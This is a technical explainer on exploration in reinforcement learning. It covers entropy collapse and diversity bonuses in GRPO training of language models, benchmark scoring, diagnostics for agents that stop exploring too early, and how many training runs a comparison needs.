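GRPO therefore already gives correct answers a smaller advantage as they become more common in the group, and no advantage once the whole group is correct. But the advantage does not depend on whether a correct answer is new. Suppose six of the eight answers reach the solution by algebra, one reaches it with a diagram, and one is wrong. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.38. If the choice of method were a single action in a softmax policy, the score for algebra would rise six times as much as the score for the diagram. The model would move further towards the method it already uses most, although both methods work.

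Li and Li (2026), in *LAD*, demonstrated this narrowing in a bandit with 50 arms, whose advantages formed three separate peaks. GRPO concentrated its probability on a single arm. The objective included a penalty for moving away from an earlier policy, and the best possible policy under that objective covers all three peaks, so the collapse came from the learning process rather than the objective. Their method trains the policy to multiply each option's old probability by a number proportional to e^(advantage/η), where η is a setting. With η = 1, if one option's advantage is 1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 2.7 and then stops growing. This method recovered all three peaks.

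### Entropy collapse

Researchers speak of entropy collapse when a model's policy entropy drops sharply during training and stays very low. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found it in a large number of training runs where nobody had taken steps to keep entropy up. They fitted the relation

R = −a e^H + b

where R is performance on test problems, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants. Suppose a is 0.2 and b is 0.8. When entropy falls from 1 to 0.5, performance rises from 0.26 to 0.47. When entropy falls from 0.5 to 0, performance rises to 0.60 and can go no higher, because no entropy remains.

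According to a summary of *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* on Leon Ericsson's blog, entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of training. By then the models had made 76% of their eventual performance gain.

Cui and colleagues also worked out that entropy falls when training most raises the scores of tokens that are already likely, as with algebra in the example. The change in entropy depends on the covariance between a token's probability and the change in its score, and that score change is proportional to the token's advantage. This covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling.

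The fit doesn't prove that a model would perform better if its entropy stayed high. A model that becomes more confident in correct answers has to lose some entropy, so part of the decline comes from learning. The ceiling also applies only to training without measures against collapse. However, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links more severe collapse to worse calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matches its accuracy less well.

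### When training finds fewer solutions than sampling

In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) tested whether training narrows a model's search for solutions. They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, on 7,500 easier maths questions or 3,840 harder ones. During training, they counted how many questions each model had answered correctly at least once. They then drew the same number of answers from each model as it was before this training.

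At first, the model in training solved new questions faster than the base model, but it then slowed down and eventually had solved fewer.

Song and colleagues conclude that when training narrows the range of a model's answers to solved questions, the narrowing spreads to unsolved ones. They found that, on questions it had not yet solved, the model in training gave fewer different answers than the base model. GRPO gives no signal on a question while every answer to it is wrong, so if training on one question affected only that question, the model would have kept answering its unsolved questions exactly as the base model does.

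A small change in probability can produce such a gap. Suppose the base model solves a question on 1% of attempts. In 512 attempts, it has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once. If training on other questions cuts the rate to 0.1%, that chance falls to 40%. The model's average accuracy can still rise if it becomes much more reliable on easier questions.

### A bonus for rare answers

Whole texts, like game screens, almost never repeat, so counting them would be useless. But the base model gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average, even over many attempts. Song and colleagues therefore counted final answers and added this bonus to the advantage:

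c × min(1, 1/√N)

Here N is how many times the model has given that answer to that question, and c is 0.1 for Llama and 0.2 for Qwen. To prevent the model from earning the bonus by attaching an unusual number to its usual reasoning, they left the final answer's tokens out of the update, so the bonus could change only the reasoning that led to the answer.

This plain version helped the models solve more questions during training, but it didn't consistently improve their results on test problems. The reason may be that the 1/√N formula guards against rewards that are low by chance, while a checkable answer gets the same reward every time. After one try the model has nothing more to learn about that answer's reward, yet the fourth try still earns half the full bonus. Song and colleagues suggest that repeating wrong answers in this way hurts performance on new problems.

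They therefore subtracted a baseline, so that rare answers gain and common ones lose. One version subtracts the average bonus of the other answers in the group. Another subtracts a constant b₀:

c × [min(1, 1/√N) − b₀]

With b₀ = 0.5, an answer gains on its first three appearances, receives a signal of exactly zero on its fourth, and loses after that. For the easier questions, b₀ was 1. The bonus never exceeds 1, so no answer gained anything, and every answer lost from its second appearance on.

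The penalty also applies to correct answers. With c = 0.2 and b₀ = 0.5, an answer that the model has given 100 times gets 0.2 × (0.1 − 0.5) = −0.08. If seven answers in a group of eight are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.38, which the penalty reduces to 0.30, so training still favours it. If all eight are correct, their advantages are zero and only the −0.08 remains, which would push the model away from the correct answer. Song and colleagues prevent this by setting all bonuses in a group to zero when every answer is correct.

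It is less clear why the constant helps. They note that subtracting the same number from every answer doesn't change the average direction of the update, because lowering every answer's score equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. The constant does change how individual samples push the model, especially how much of the pushing is negative.

Another version does not use history and penalises repetition within the group. In a group of eight, an answer that matches three others gets −3/8 multiplied by c. Rewarding unique answers instead gave no meaningful improvement.

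The table shows average results on test problems at the end of training. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of problems the model solves with one answer. The second is pass@32, the percentage for which at least one of 32 sampled answers is correct.

| Bonus | Llama, easier questions | Llama, harder questions | Qwen, easier questions | Qwen, harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 21.5 / 39.5 | 19.6 / 36.2 | 38.1 / 59.3 | 39.9 / 58.0 |
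| Plain count | 23.3 / 42.5 | 20.8 / 38.8 | 37.2 / 58.2 | 39.2 / 58.0 |
| Count minus group average | 23.3 / 41.4 | 22.1 / 37.2 | 38.7 / 58.6 | 40.7 / 60.3 |
| Count minus constant | 22.8 / 41.7 | 24.2 / 39.3 | 39.1 / 57.8 | 41.9 / 58.9 |
| Penalty within the group | 23.8 / 42.6 | 22.7 / 41.0 | 38.2 / 61.0 | 41.2 / 59.4 |

The constant baseline gave the best single answers in three of the four columns, and the penalty within the group gave the best pass@32, also in three of the four. The gains are at most a few points, over three runs each. On the easier questions, Qwen's pass@32 was lower with the constant baseline than with no bonus.

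All five methods also lost variety late in training. Llama with plain GRPO peaked at a pass@32 of 47.4 on the harder questions but finished at 36.2. In every column, stopping plain GRPO at its peak would have raised pass@32 by more than any bonus did, although a designer would need a separate set of problems to find that peak.

A model rewarded for answers that were rare in earlier rounds can still write the same rare answer eight times in one group. Penalising repeats only within the group discourages this, but the model can then cycle through the same eight wrong answers in every round. In practice, the within-group penalty increased variety mainly on unsolved questions, where it was needed. On those questions, Qwen gave 5.4 different answers per group of eight with the penalty and 4.8 with plain GRPO. On solved questions, it gave 2.3 with either.

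Song and colleagues analysed a simplified bandit in which K lines of reasoning lead to only m final answers. They proved that a small m doesn't help by itself. If only one line of reasoning in 10,000 leads to the correct answer, a learner may still have to try thousands of them. But if the learner can see one line of reasoning and recognise all the others that lead to the same answer, its regret over T rounds grows roughly as √(mT), with no dependence on K. The bonus therefore relies on the model's ability to generalise from one wrong solution to similar ones.

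### Penalising only repeated errors

Applying the penalty for repetition only to errors avoids penalising correct answers. *The Past Is Not Past* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called MEDS. The method is also meant to recognise when two different wrong answers come from the same mistake, which a count of final answers would miss.

For each wrong answer, MEDS looks at the first token of the final answer and records the score that each of the network's last 14 layers gives to that token. Answers with similar lists of scores go into the same cluster, on the assumption that the model reached them in a similar way. The training system keeps these clusters throughout training, separately for each question, and subtracts from the reward

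min(α ln(C + 1), β)

where C is the size of the error's cluster. For two of the three models tested, α was 0.1 and β was 0.2. If the logarithm is the natural one, an error in a cluster of two costs 0.11, and an error in a cluster of five costs 0.18. The penalty reaches its limit at seven. Since the model writes 16 answers to a question in each round, a common mistake can reach the limit in the first round, and repeating it hundreds of times costs no more.

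Such a penalty can give the model something to learn from a group with no correct answers. Suppose seven of eight wrong answers belong to a large cluster and each loses 0.2, while the eighth is an unusual error and loses nothing. When the answers are scored against one another, the seven get −0.38 each and the unusual error gets 2.65, as much as a lone correct answer would. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the penalty, so setting β to 0.02 would give the same result. The model therefore moves strongly towards an answer that is still wrong. This may help it escape a persistent mistake, but it also means that a small β doesn't always have a small effect. Discarding groups with no correct answers would avoid this problem but also lose the benefit.

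The next table shows averages over five sets of maths problems, again giving the percentage solved with one answer and then with at least one of 128 answers. DAPO is a variant of GRPO, and MEDS modifies DAPO. The entropy method adds an entropy term to GRPO's advantages.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 / 75.4 | 14.6 / 75.7 | 53.9 / 75.6 |
| GRPO | 45.6 / 74.2 | 51.9 / 81.4 | 50.4 / 78.0 |
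| GRPO with entropy term | 44.1 / 73.8 | 53.6 / 80.3 | 54.8 / 77.6 |
| DAPO | 46.6 / 80.3 | 55.6 / 82.9 | 63.1 / 80.2 |
| MEDS | 52.5 / 81.8 | 56.5 / 84.0 | 66.7 / 84.6 |

MEDS has the highest average in every column. Liu and colleagues report gains of up to 4.13 points with one answer, but that figure is relative to the untrained Qwen3-1.7B, which did better than the same model trained with GRPO or DAPO. The comparison with DAPO is more informative because the penalty is the main difference between the two methods. MEDS beat DAPO by 5.9, 0.9 and 3.6 points with one answer, and by 1.5, 1.2 and 4.4 points with 128. The table doesn't show how much results varied between training runs, so the smaller gains could be chance.

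MEDS does not directly preserve variety among correct solutions. In the example with algebra and the diagram, it would leave the drift towards algebra unchanged.

### Rewarding the group for a single success

If users will draw many answers and keep the best, training can reward the model for the best answer in a set. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* that entropy and count bonuses need careful tuning against the task reward. They instead train the model to maximise pass@k directly.

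An answer then gets credit only for what it adds to the best of the other k − 1 answers. With rewards of 0 and 1, a correct answer earns credit only if all the others are wrong. If each answer is correct with probability p, a correct answer's expected credit is

(1 − p)^(k − 1)

With k = 8, this is 0.48 when p is 0.1 but 0.008 when p is 0.5. The reward for repeated success falls much faster than under GRPO, so training shifts towards questions the model rarely solves.

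Takashiro and colleagues reduced the random variation in this kind of training by subtracting a suitable baseline. Their method achieved a higher average pass@256 than an earlier method for the same objective, by 5.2% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and by 2.4% on a smaller Llama model.

The objective suits a user who can check many answers. If each answer has a 50% chance of being correct, a group of eight contains at least one correct answer 99.6% of the time, so improving the model further barely raises the objective. But a user who asks the question only once will still get a wrong answer half the time.

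### Why entropy bonuses can spoil long answers

In the two-action example, an entropy bonus kept some probability on the rarer action. A language model has tens of thousands of rare actions at each step, and most of them make no sense. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, argue that an entropy bonus moves probability onto these tokens as well as onto sensible alternatives, and that the damage builds up with length. If the model picks a nonsensical token with probability ε at each step, and one such token ruins the answer, an answer of T tokens survives with probability

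(1 − ε)^T

With ε = 0.001, this is 97% for 32 tokens, 60% for 512 and under 2% for 4,096.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by varying the maximum length of its answers. On maths problems with a limit of 512 tokens, a small entropy bonus improved accuracy. With limits of 4,096 tokens or more, every bonus they tried reduced it. They also used Countdown, a task where the model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. With a limit of 32 tokens, small bonuses helped again, but the largest lowered accuracy by 30 points. With a limit of 512, the largest bonus lowered accuracy from 64.1% to almost zero.

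The results fit the explanation, but the formula is too pessimistic because a model can sometimes notice an error and correct it. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that self-correction and words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "because" and "however", tend to occur where entropy is high. Some uncertainty is therefore useful, but a bonus that raises entropy everywhere can't target the useful uncertainty.

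Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, give a related reason why the bonus is hard to tune. Qwen2.5-7B has 152,064 tokens to choose from, and on average fewer than five of them have a probability above one in a million. The entropy formula gives each token a factor of |1 + ln p|, which puts the most weight on the least likely tokens: the factor is 0.3 at p = 0.5 and 12.8 at one in a million. But the push on a token's score is also proportional to its probability, as in the two-action case, so each rare token receives very little. Hu and colleagues therefore present their total as a diagnostic of where the pressure goes, not as the size of the update.

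Both teams propose ways to encourage exploration without encouraging nonsense. Huang and colleagues reward entropy only among the most plausible tokens, for example the top two, and report consistently better results than with an ordinary entropy bonus. Hu and colleagues add a random number from a small set, such as 1 to 10, to half the prompts during training. They reward the model for being confident when the prompt includes a number, and for keeping some entropy when it doesn't. The model can then produce different solutions for different numbers, each with high confidence. Users don't need to supply a number after training.

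### Disagreement about which remedies work

Cui and colleagues proposed two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which restrict updates to the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. In the method's *Recipe* in the documentation for verl, a training library, they report average improvements over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

Other teams have since trained models with these remedies, and with the entropy term from *Reasoning with Exploration*, to compare with their own methods. The table shows the difference in percentage points between each remedy's average single-answer accuracy on maths problems and plain GRPO's.

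| Tested by | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov | Entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | −1.9 | −1.9 | – |
| Li and Li | +1.0 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, three models | – | – | −1.6, +1.7, +4.4 |

The negative results aren't strict replications, because the teams used different training settings and test problems. Each team was also promoting its own method and had less reason to tune the competing ones. But the differences between the teams' results are as large as the improvements such papers typically report, so a designer shouldn't assume, without testing, that a published gain will carry over to another model.

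There is even less evidence on novelty bonuses. Yang and colleagues list six ways of adapting intrinsic rewards to language models, including versions of random network distillation and pseudo-counts, but find no study that compares them on the same benchmark. They warn that a bonus for unlikely tokens can reward incoherent text. Bonuses for whole solutions partly avoid this problem, but it is unclear whether they detect new ideas or only new wording. Yang and colleagues also describe FR3E, a method inspired by Go-Explore. FR3E returns to the points in a solution where entropy is highest and writes new continuations from there.

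### Exploring after training

A language model can also explore after training, when its weights no longer change. It reads a record of its earlier actions and their results, then chooses the next action. No bonus or exploration schedule operates at this stage, so how well the model explores depends on what it learned in training.

Early tests used simple bandits. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (Krishnamurthy et al., 2024) and *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied et al., 2025) found that models tended to be greedy, like the agent that abandoned option B after one failure.

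A newer test uses unfamiliar games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of turn-based games that come with no instructions and no stated objective. The player has to discover by acting what each game's rules are and what counts as winning. The scoring, which *Schema* (2026) sets out, takes account of how many actions the player needs. Level l of a game has weight l, and a player who completes it earns that weight multiplied by

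min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where h is the number of actions a person needed when playing for the first time and a is the number the player used. The score is the total divided by the sum of all the weights, and it can't exceed the share of the weights that belongs to completed levels.

Suppose a game has three levels, with weights 1, 2 and 3. A model matches the human on the first level, takes twice as many actions on the second, and never completes the third. Its score is (1 + 2 × 0.25)/6, or 25%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human loses three quarters of the credit for a level, so it has to explore enough to work out the rules and then stop exploring.

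*ARC-AGI-3* reports that leading AI systems scored below 1% on its benchmark when it appeared in March 2026. *DiG-bench* (2026) cites a July post from OpenAI titled *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. The title suggests that a model's score depends partly on the settings it runs with, so a low score doesn't always mean that the model itself explores badly.

The games and the bandits test different skills, so a higher score on the games doesn't show that a model has stopped being greedy. Players lose credit for wasted actions in the games, but in a bandit with random payoffs they may need to repeat an action that has just failed. Choices between prices or advertisements also have results that vary by chance, so a current model meant to make them is best tested on choices of that kind.

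## Telling a finished agent from one that stopped too early

During training, an agent's average return eventually stops rising, and the flat curve doesn't show why. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) reports agents' scores on 60 Atari games at several points in training. An agent with ε-greedy exploration had nearly finished Pong, where its score rose from 20.1 to 20.3 between 100 and 200 million frames and the maximum is 21. It was stuck in Montezuma's Revenge, where it stayed at 780 over the same period, although an agent with a novelty bonus scored 5,199. In Private Eye it just needed more training, as it had 128 points after 50 million frames but 26,039 after 200 million.

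If the curve stays flat, the agent may have solved the task, or it may never have tried a better strategy. It may also have tried one and failed to learn it, or its network may no longer be able to learn. Four tests help distinguish these causes. They require the designer to keep three records from the start: the return of every episode (with task reward and bonus separate), past experience, and regular copies of the network, called checkpoints.

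### Compare the best episodes with the current policy

The first test needs little new training or computation. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compares the policy's average return with the average of the best 5% of episodes the agent has collected. Dividing by the progress since the start of training makes tasks comparable:

gap = (Jbest − Jpolicy) / (Jbest − Jstart)

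Here the three J terms are the average returns of the best episodes, the current policy and the untrained policy. A gap of 0 means the current policy matches its best episodes, and a gap of 1 means it is no better than the untrained policy. The best episodes can come from all of training or only from the replay buffer. Using only the buffer is fairer, because the agent can still learn from those episodes.

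Berseth tested DQN and PPO with four random seeds each. In HalfCheetah, a fairly easy task with a simulated running robot, there was almost no gap. In Montezuma's Revenge, the policy's return stayed near zero although the agent kept producing much better episodes. This agent was DQN according to the paper's text but PPO according to the caption. Across five games chosen to represent the full Atari set, the gap was about 0.68, and it was similar whether the best episodes were recent or not. In many individual tasks, the gap didn't shrink with more training.

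A large gap suggests that the agent found something better and failed to learn it, but luck can also produce one. If a policy's returns follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 50, its best 5% of episodes average about 203, even if no better strategy exists. Berseth therefore also used games without randomness, where repeating the best sequence of actions gives the same score. The policies still fell short of that score. In a small version of Breakout, though, switching off DQN's random actions brought the policy close to its best 5%, so those actions had caused much of the gap. In a small version of Space Invaders, Berseth found a large gap even without random actions.

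A designer should measure the policy with exploratory actions turned off, if it can work without them, and replay the best episodes if the simulator allows it. Watching a few of these episodes also helps distinguish a better strategy from a lucky start. For language models, a similar comparison is between pass@k and single-answer accuracy.

### Restore exploration from a checkpoint

If the gap is small, the agent has either finished or never found anything better. To find out which, the designer can copy a checkpoint several times, restore the bonus or raise the exploration rate in half of the copies, and keep training the others unchanged. The unchanged copies show the effect of more training alone. Restoring the bonus can lower task reward at first, so the designer should check whether the agent reaches new places and has better individual episodes before expecting a higher average.

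If the copies with extra exploration produce better episodes, the agent had stopped too early. A lack of better episodes is weaker evidence that it has finished, because restoring the bonus may only send the agent back through places it already knows, as can happen after detachment. Starting some episodes in other situations avoids this problem.

*Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) describes a drone that had to fly through two narrow gaps in a row. It needed to slow down before the second gap, but its reward for forward progress favoured keeping up speed, and the policy never learned to get through. When training started some episodes in more informative states, including hovering, the agent learned to slow down.

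*RICE* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to change the starting points. It derives an upper bound on how far a retrained policy can fall short of the best one. The bound is proportional to the largest ratio, across all situations, of how often the best policy visits a situation to how often the agent does. If the best policy spends 10% of its time in a room where the agent spends 0.1%, the ratio for that room is 100. Starting enough episodes there to raise the agent's share to 5% lowers the ratio to 2.

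Extra exploration can also affect the network. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that the amount of random variation in a PPO agent's actions significantly affects how much plasticity its network loses. An improvement after this test may therefore have more than one cause.

### Fit the network to fresh targets

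The third test checks whether the network can still learn. The designer trains a copy of it on arbitrary targets, as Lyle and colleagues did, and does the same with a new network of the same design. This comparison follows *AltNet* (2025), which defines a network as having lost plasticity if training can't improve it as effectively as a freshly initialised one.

Counting inactive units or measuring feature rank takes less work, but *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) constructs counterexamples in which several widely used measures fail. Such measures are useful as warnings, which the designer should confirm by training the network on something.

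The designer should also record the largest value estimate in each training batch. If rewards are at most 1 per step and γ is 0.99, no true value can exceed 100, so an estimate of 5,000 means the estimates have become unstable. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this measure to distinguish instability from plasticity loss. Its results suggest that instability can ruin an agent's performance, especially in noisy environments, while plasticity loss alone tends to cause a gradual decline. Plasticity loss was greatest very early in training, so an early checkpoint is worth testing too.

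This test matters even if restoring exploration changed nothing. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) explains that an uncertainty bonus keeps changing as the agent learns, and that a policy may stop reaching informative places if its network can't keep up. In a U-shaped maze without task reward, pulling the weights more strongly towards new random values improved exploration. An agent with a damaged network can therefore fail to respond to a restored bonus and look as if it has nothing left to find.

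### Retrain a new network on the stored data

The last test is to train a new network and a copy of the old one on the agent's stored experience, with the same number of updates for each. If the new network ends up with the better policy, the old one was limiting the agent. If both do badly even though the data contain good episodes, the cause may be the learning method, its settings or the rarity of those episodes.

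A network that learns only from stored data can overrate actions that are rare in the data, and it can't try them to correct the error. So if both networks fail, the designer should let each collect some new experience before concluding that the method is at fault. A designer using PPO can run this test only if they have saved the agent's experience.

The table gives the typical readings for each cause. Several causes can occur together, so no single row settles the matter.

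| Reading | Task solved | Never met a better strategy | Met it but didn't learn it | Network can no longer learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | Flat, near the maximum if it is known | Flat, possibly far below the maximum | Flat, with some much better episodes | Flat or slowly falling |
| Bonus | Small wherever it matters | Small on familiar routes, large in neglected places | Any level | Any level, with little effect on behaviour |
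| Policy entropy | Often low | Low or high | Low or high | Low or high |
| Coverage of situations | Includes all the useful ones | Stalled, with useful ones missing | Includes the better ones | Stalled or shrinking |
| Best episodes against policy | Small gap, apart from luck | Small gap, apart from luck | Large gap | Large gap if the agent has met something better |
| Response to more exploration | No better episodes | Better episodes appear | More good episodes, but the average lags | Little change |
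| Fit to fresh targets | Usually close to a new network's | Close to a new network's | Close to a new network's | Clearly worse than a new network's |
| New network on stored data | No better policy | No better policy | Little or no gain over the old network | Better policy than the old network's |

### An invented case

Suppose a simulated robot delivers parcels in a building with 40 rooms. The numbers are invented. Before training, the robot delivers 2 parcels per episode. After 8 million training steps, it averages 12, and it still averages 12 after 20 million. The bonus it receives has fallen to 1% of its starting value, policy entropy is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the robot has visited 22 rooms.

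1. The best 5% of episodes average 14 parcels, so the gap is (14 − 12)/(14 − 2), or 0.17. Recordings show the robot using its usual route on days when more parcels happened to be waiting there. It has not met a better strategy.
2. The designer makes 20 copies of the checkpoint and restores the bonus in ten of them. After 2 million more steps, the ten unchanged copies still deliver about 12 parcels. Seven of the other ten have found a loading bay behind a heavy door, and their best episodes average 25. But their policies average only 13, so the gap is now (25 − 13)/(25 − 2), or 0.52.
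3. The designer trains the old network on random targets. Its average squared error ends at 0.30, compared with 0.05 for a new network.
4. A new network trained on the data from the seven successful copies delivers 22 parcels. The old network, trained on the same data, delivers 14.

The robot had stopped exploring too early, and its network had also lost the ability to learn from what it later found. Restoring only the bonus would have raised its deliveries by about one parcel, and a new network without the bonus would have had no data about the loading bay. A designer who ran only the first test might have concluded from the small gap that the robot had finished.

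### Why policy entropy can mislead

An agent that picks one of two actions 99% of the time has an entropy of 0.056, whether that action is the better or the worse one. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2018) notes that an agent may converge to a poor policy if it doesn't sample enough different situations and actions. Entropy measured during training also covers only the situations the agent visits, so an unexplored room has no effect on it.

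High entropy isn't evidence of useful exploration either. In the 20-room corridor, an agent that picks doors at random has the maximum entropy for two options, 0.69 per choice, but almost never reaches room 11. Another agent might walk straight to room 10 and choose at random only there. Its entropy averages 0.06 over the 11 choices, and it reaches room 11 on half its attempts.

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) calls random variation in actions "dithering". In deep exploration, by contrast, an agent may choose an action because it leads to a place where the agent can learn something later. Metoyer's agents with a free reset action had nearly maximum entropy but still didn't learn the task.

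Entropy is therefore most useful alongside a measure of coverage. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends the number of rooms visited as the measure for Montezuma's Revenge. In other tasks, the designer has to decide which differences between situations matter, as when defining the cells in Go-Explore.

### Whether a bonus that works in one game works in others

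Bellemare and colleagues took their success in Montezuma's Revenge as a strong sign that pseudo-counts help exploration. Ali Taïga and colleagues tested whether such results carry over. They trained the same agent, Rainbow, with each of four bonuses for 200 million frames per game and averaged the training curves over five runs. Two of the bonuses used pseudo-counts, one with the original density model and one with PixelCNN. The others were random network distillation (RND) and prediction error with learned features. The table gives final scores for six of the 60 games.

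| Game | ε-greedy, no bonus | RND | Pseudo-counts, original | Pseudo-counts, PixelCNN | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 2,796 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,333 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 26,364 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,537 | 1,556 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 11,821 | 27,028 | 11,186 | 15,470 |
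| Chopper Command | 12,578 | 2,675 | 12,133 | 12,396 | 11,595 |

Every bonus helped in Montezuma's Revenge, but over the full set of games, each one raised some scores and lowered others by roughly as much. Ali Taïga and colleagues had tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, so they retuned two on five other games, but the overall result didn't change. Training for a billion frames didn't help in the games where exploration is hard, except with RND in Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers suggest that the bonus may collapse once an agent stops making progress. One possible reason for the small gains is that the Rainbow agent already replays surprising experiences more often, so it may not need a bonus to learn from a rare event.

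That comparison is old, but Chen and colleagues later found a similar pattern with PPO, where adding RND hurt about as often as it helped. Adaptive methods have done better, including Agent57 and Chen and colleagues' own EIPO. So bonuses don't always fail outside Montezuma's Revenge, but a fixed bonus tuned on one game is a poor default.

Berseth gives another reason why final scores alone can't settle the question. Adding RND to DQN and PPO raised their returns but also widened the gap between their best episodes and their policies. Some of that widening may come from more varied behaviour, which produces more extreme episodes. But the gap would also widen if the bonus led an agent to better strategies faster than the agent could learn them. In that case, reporting only the policy's score would understate how much the bonus helps exploration.

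### How many runs a claim needs

Two runs of the same agent can end very differently, because chance affects the network's starting weights, the agent's actions and often the environment. Suppose two methods each have a 50% chance of solving a task in any given run. If a designer runs each method with five random seeds, there is a 34% chance that one method will solve the task in at least two more runs than the other, for example in four runs against two.

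Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured this problem on 26 Atari games. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each game, then repeatedly drew smaller samples of runs to see what a typical study would have reported. They found that comparing algorithms by their median score across games, as researchers often do, takes roughly 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that had seemed enough. Most studies of these games had used three or five runs. When they artificially raised one algorithm's scores by 25%, detecting the difference with medians took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% increase took 100.

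For studies that can't do so many runs, they recommend the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all runs and games, drops the highest and lowest quarters, and averages the rest. They also recommend reporting a range of plausible values, estimated by repeatedly resampling the runs within each game. This method worked well with ten runs, but with three the ranges were too narrow.

They warn against reporting the highest score reached during training as if it were the final one. When they scored an algorithm called DER by its maximum, its score was far above the published result of CURL, a rival that had seemed better partly because it was scored that way. The best episodes in the first diagnostic test are also maxima. They can show what an agent has found, but they shouldn't replace its average return in a comparison.

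The same care applies to copies of a checkpoint. In the parcel example, seven of ten copies with a restored bonus found the loading bay, and none of the ten unchanged copies did. If the bonus made no difference, all seven successes would fall in the bonus group only about once in 650 cases. With three copies of each kind and two successes, both would fall in the bonus group by chance one time in five. But all 20 copies share a single training history, so the test can show that this robot stopped too early but not how often the training method causes robots to do so. To measure that, the designer has to train several robots from the beginning.
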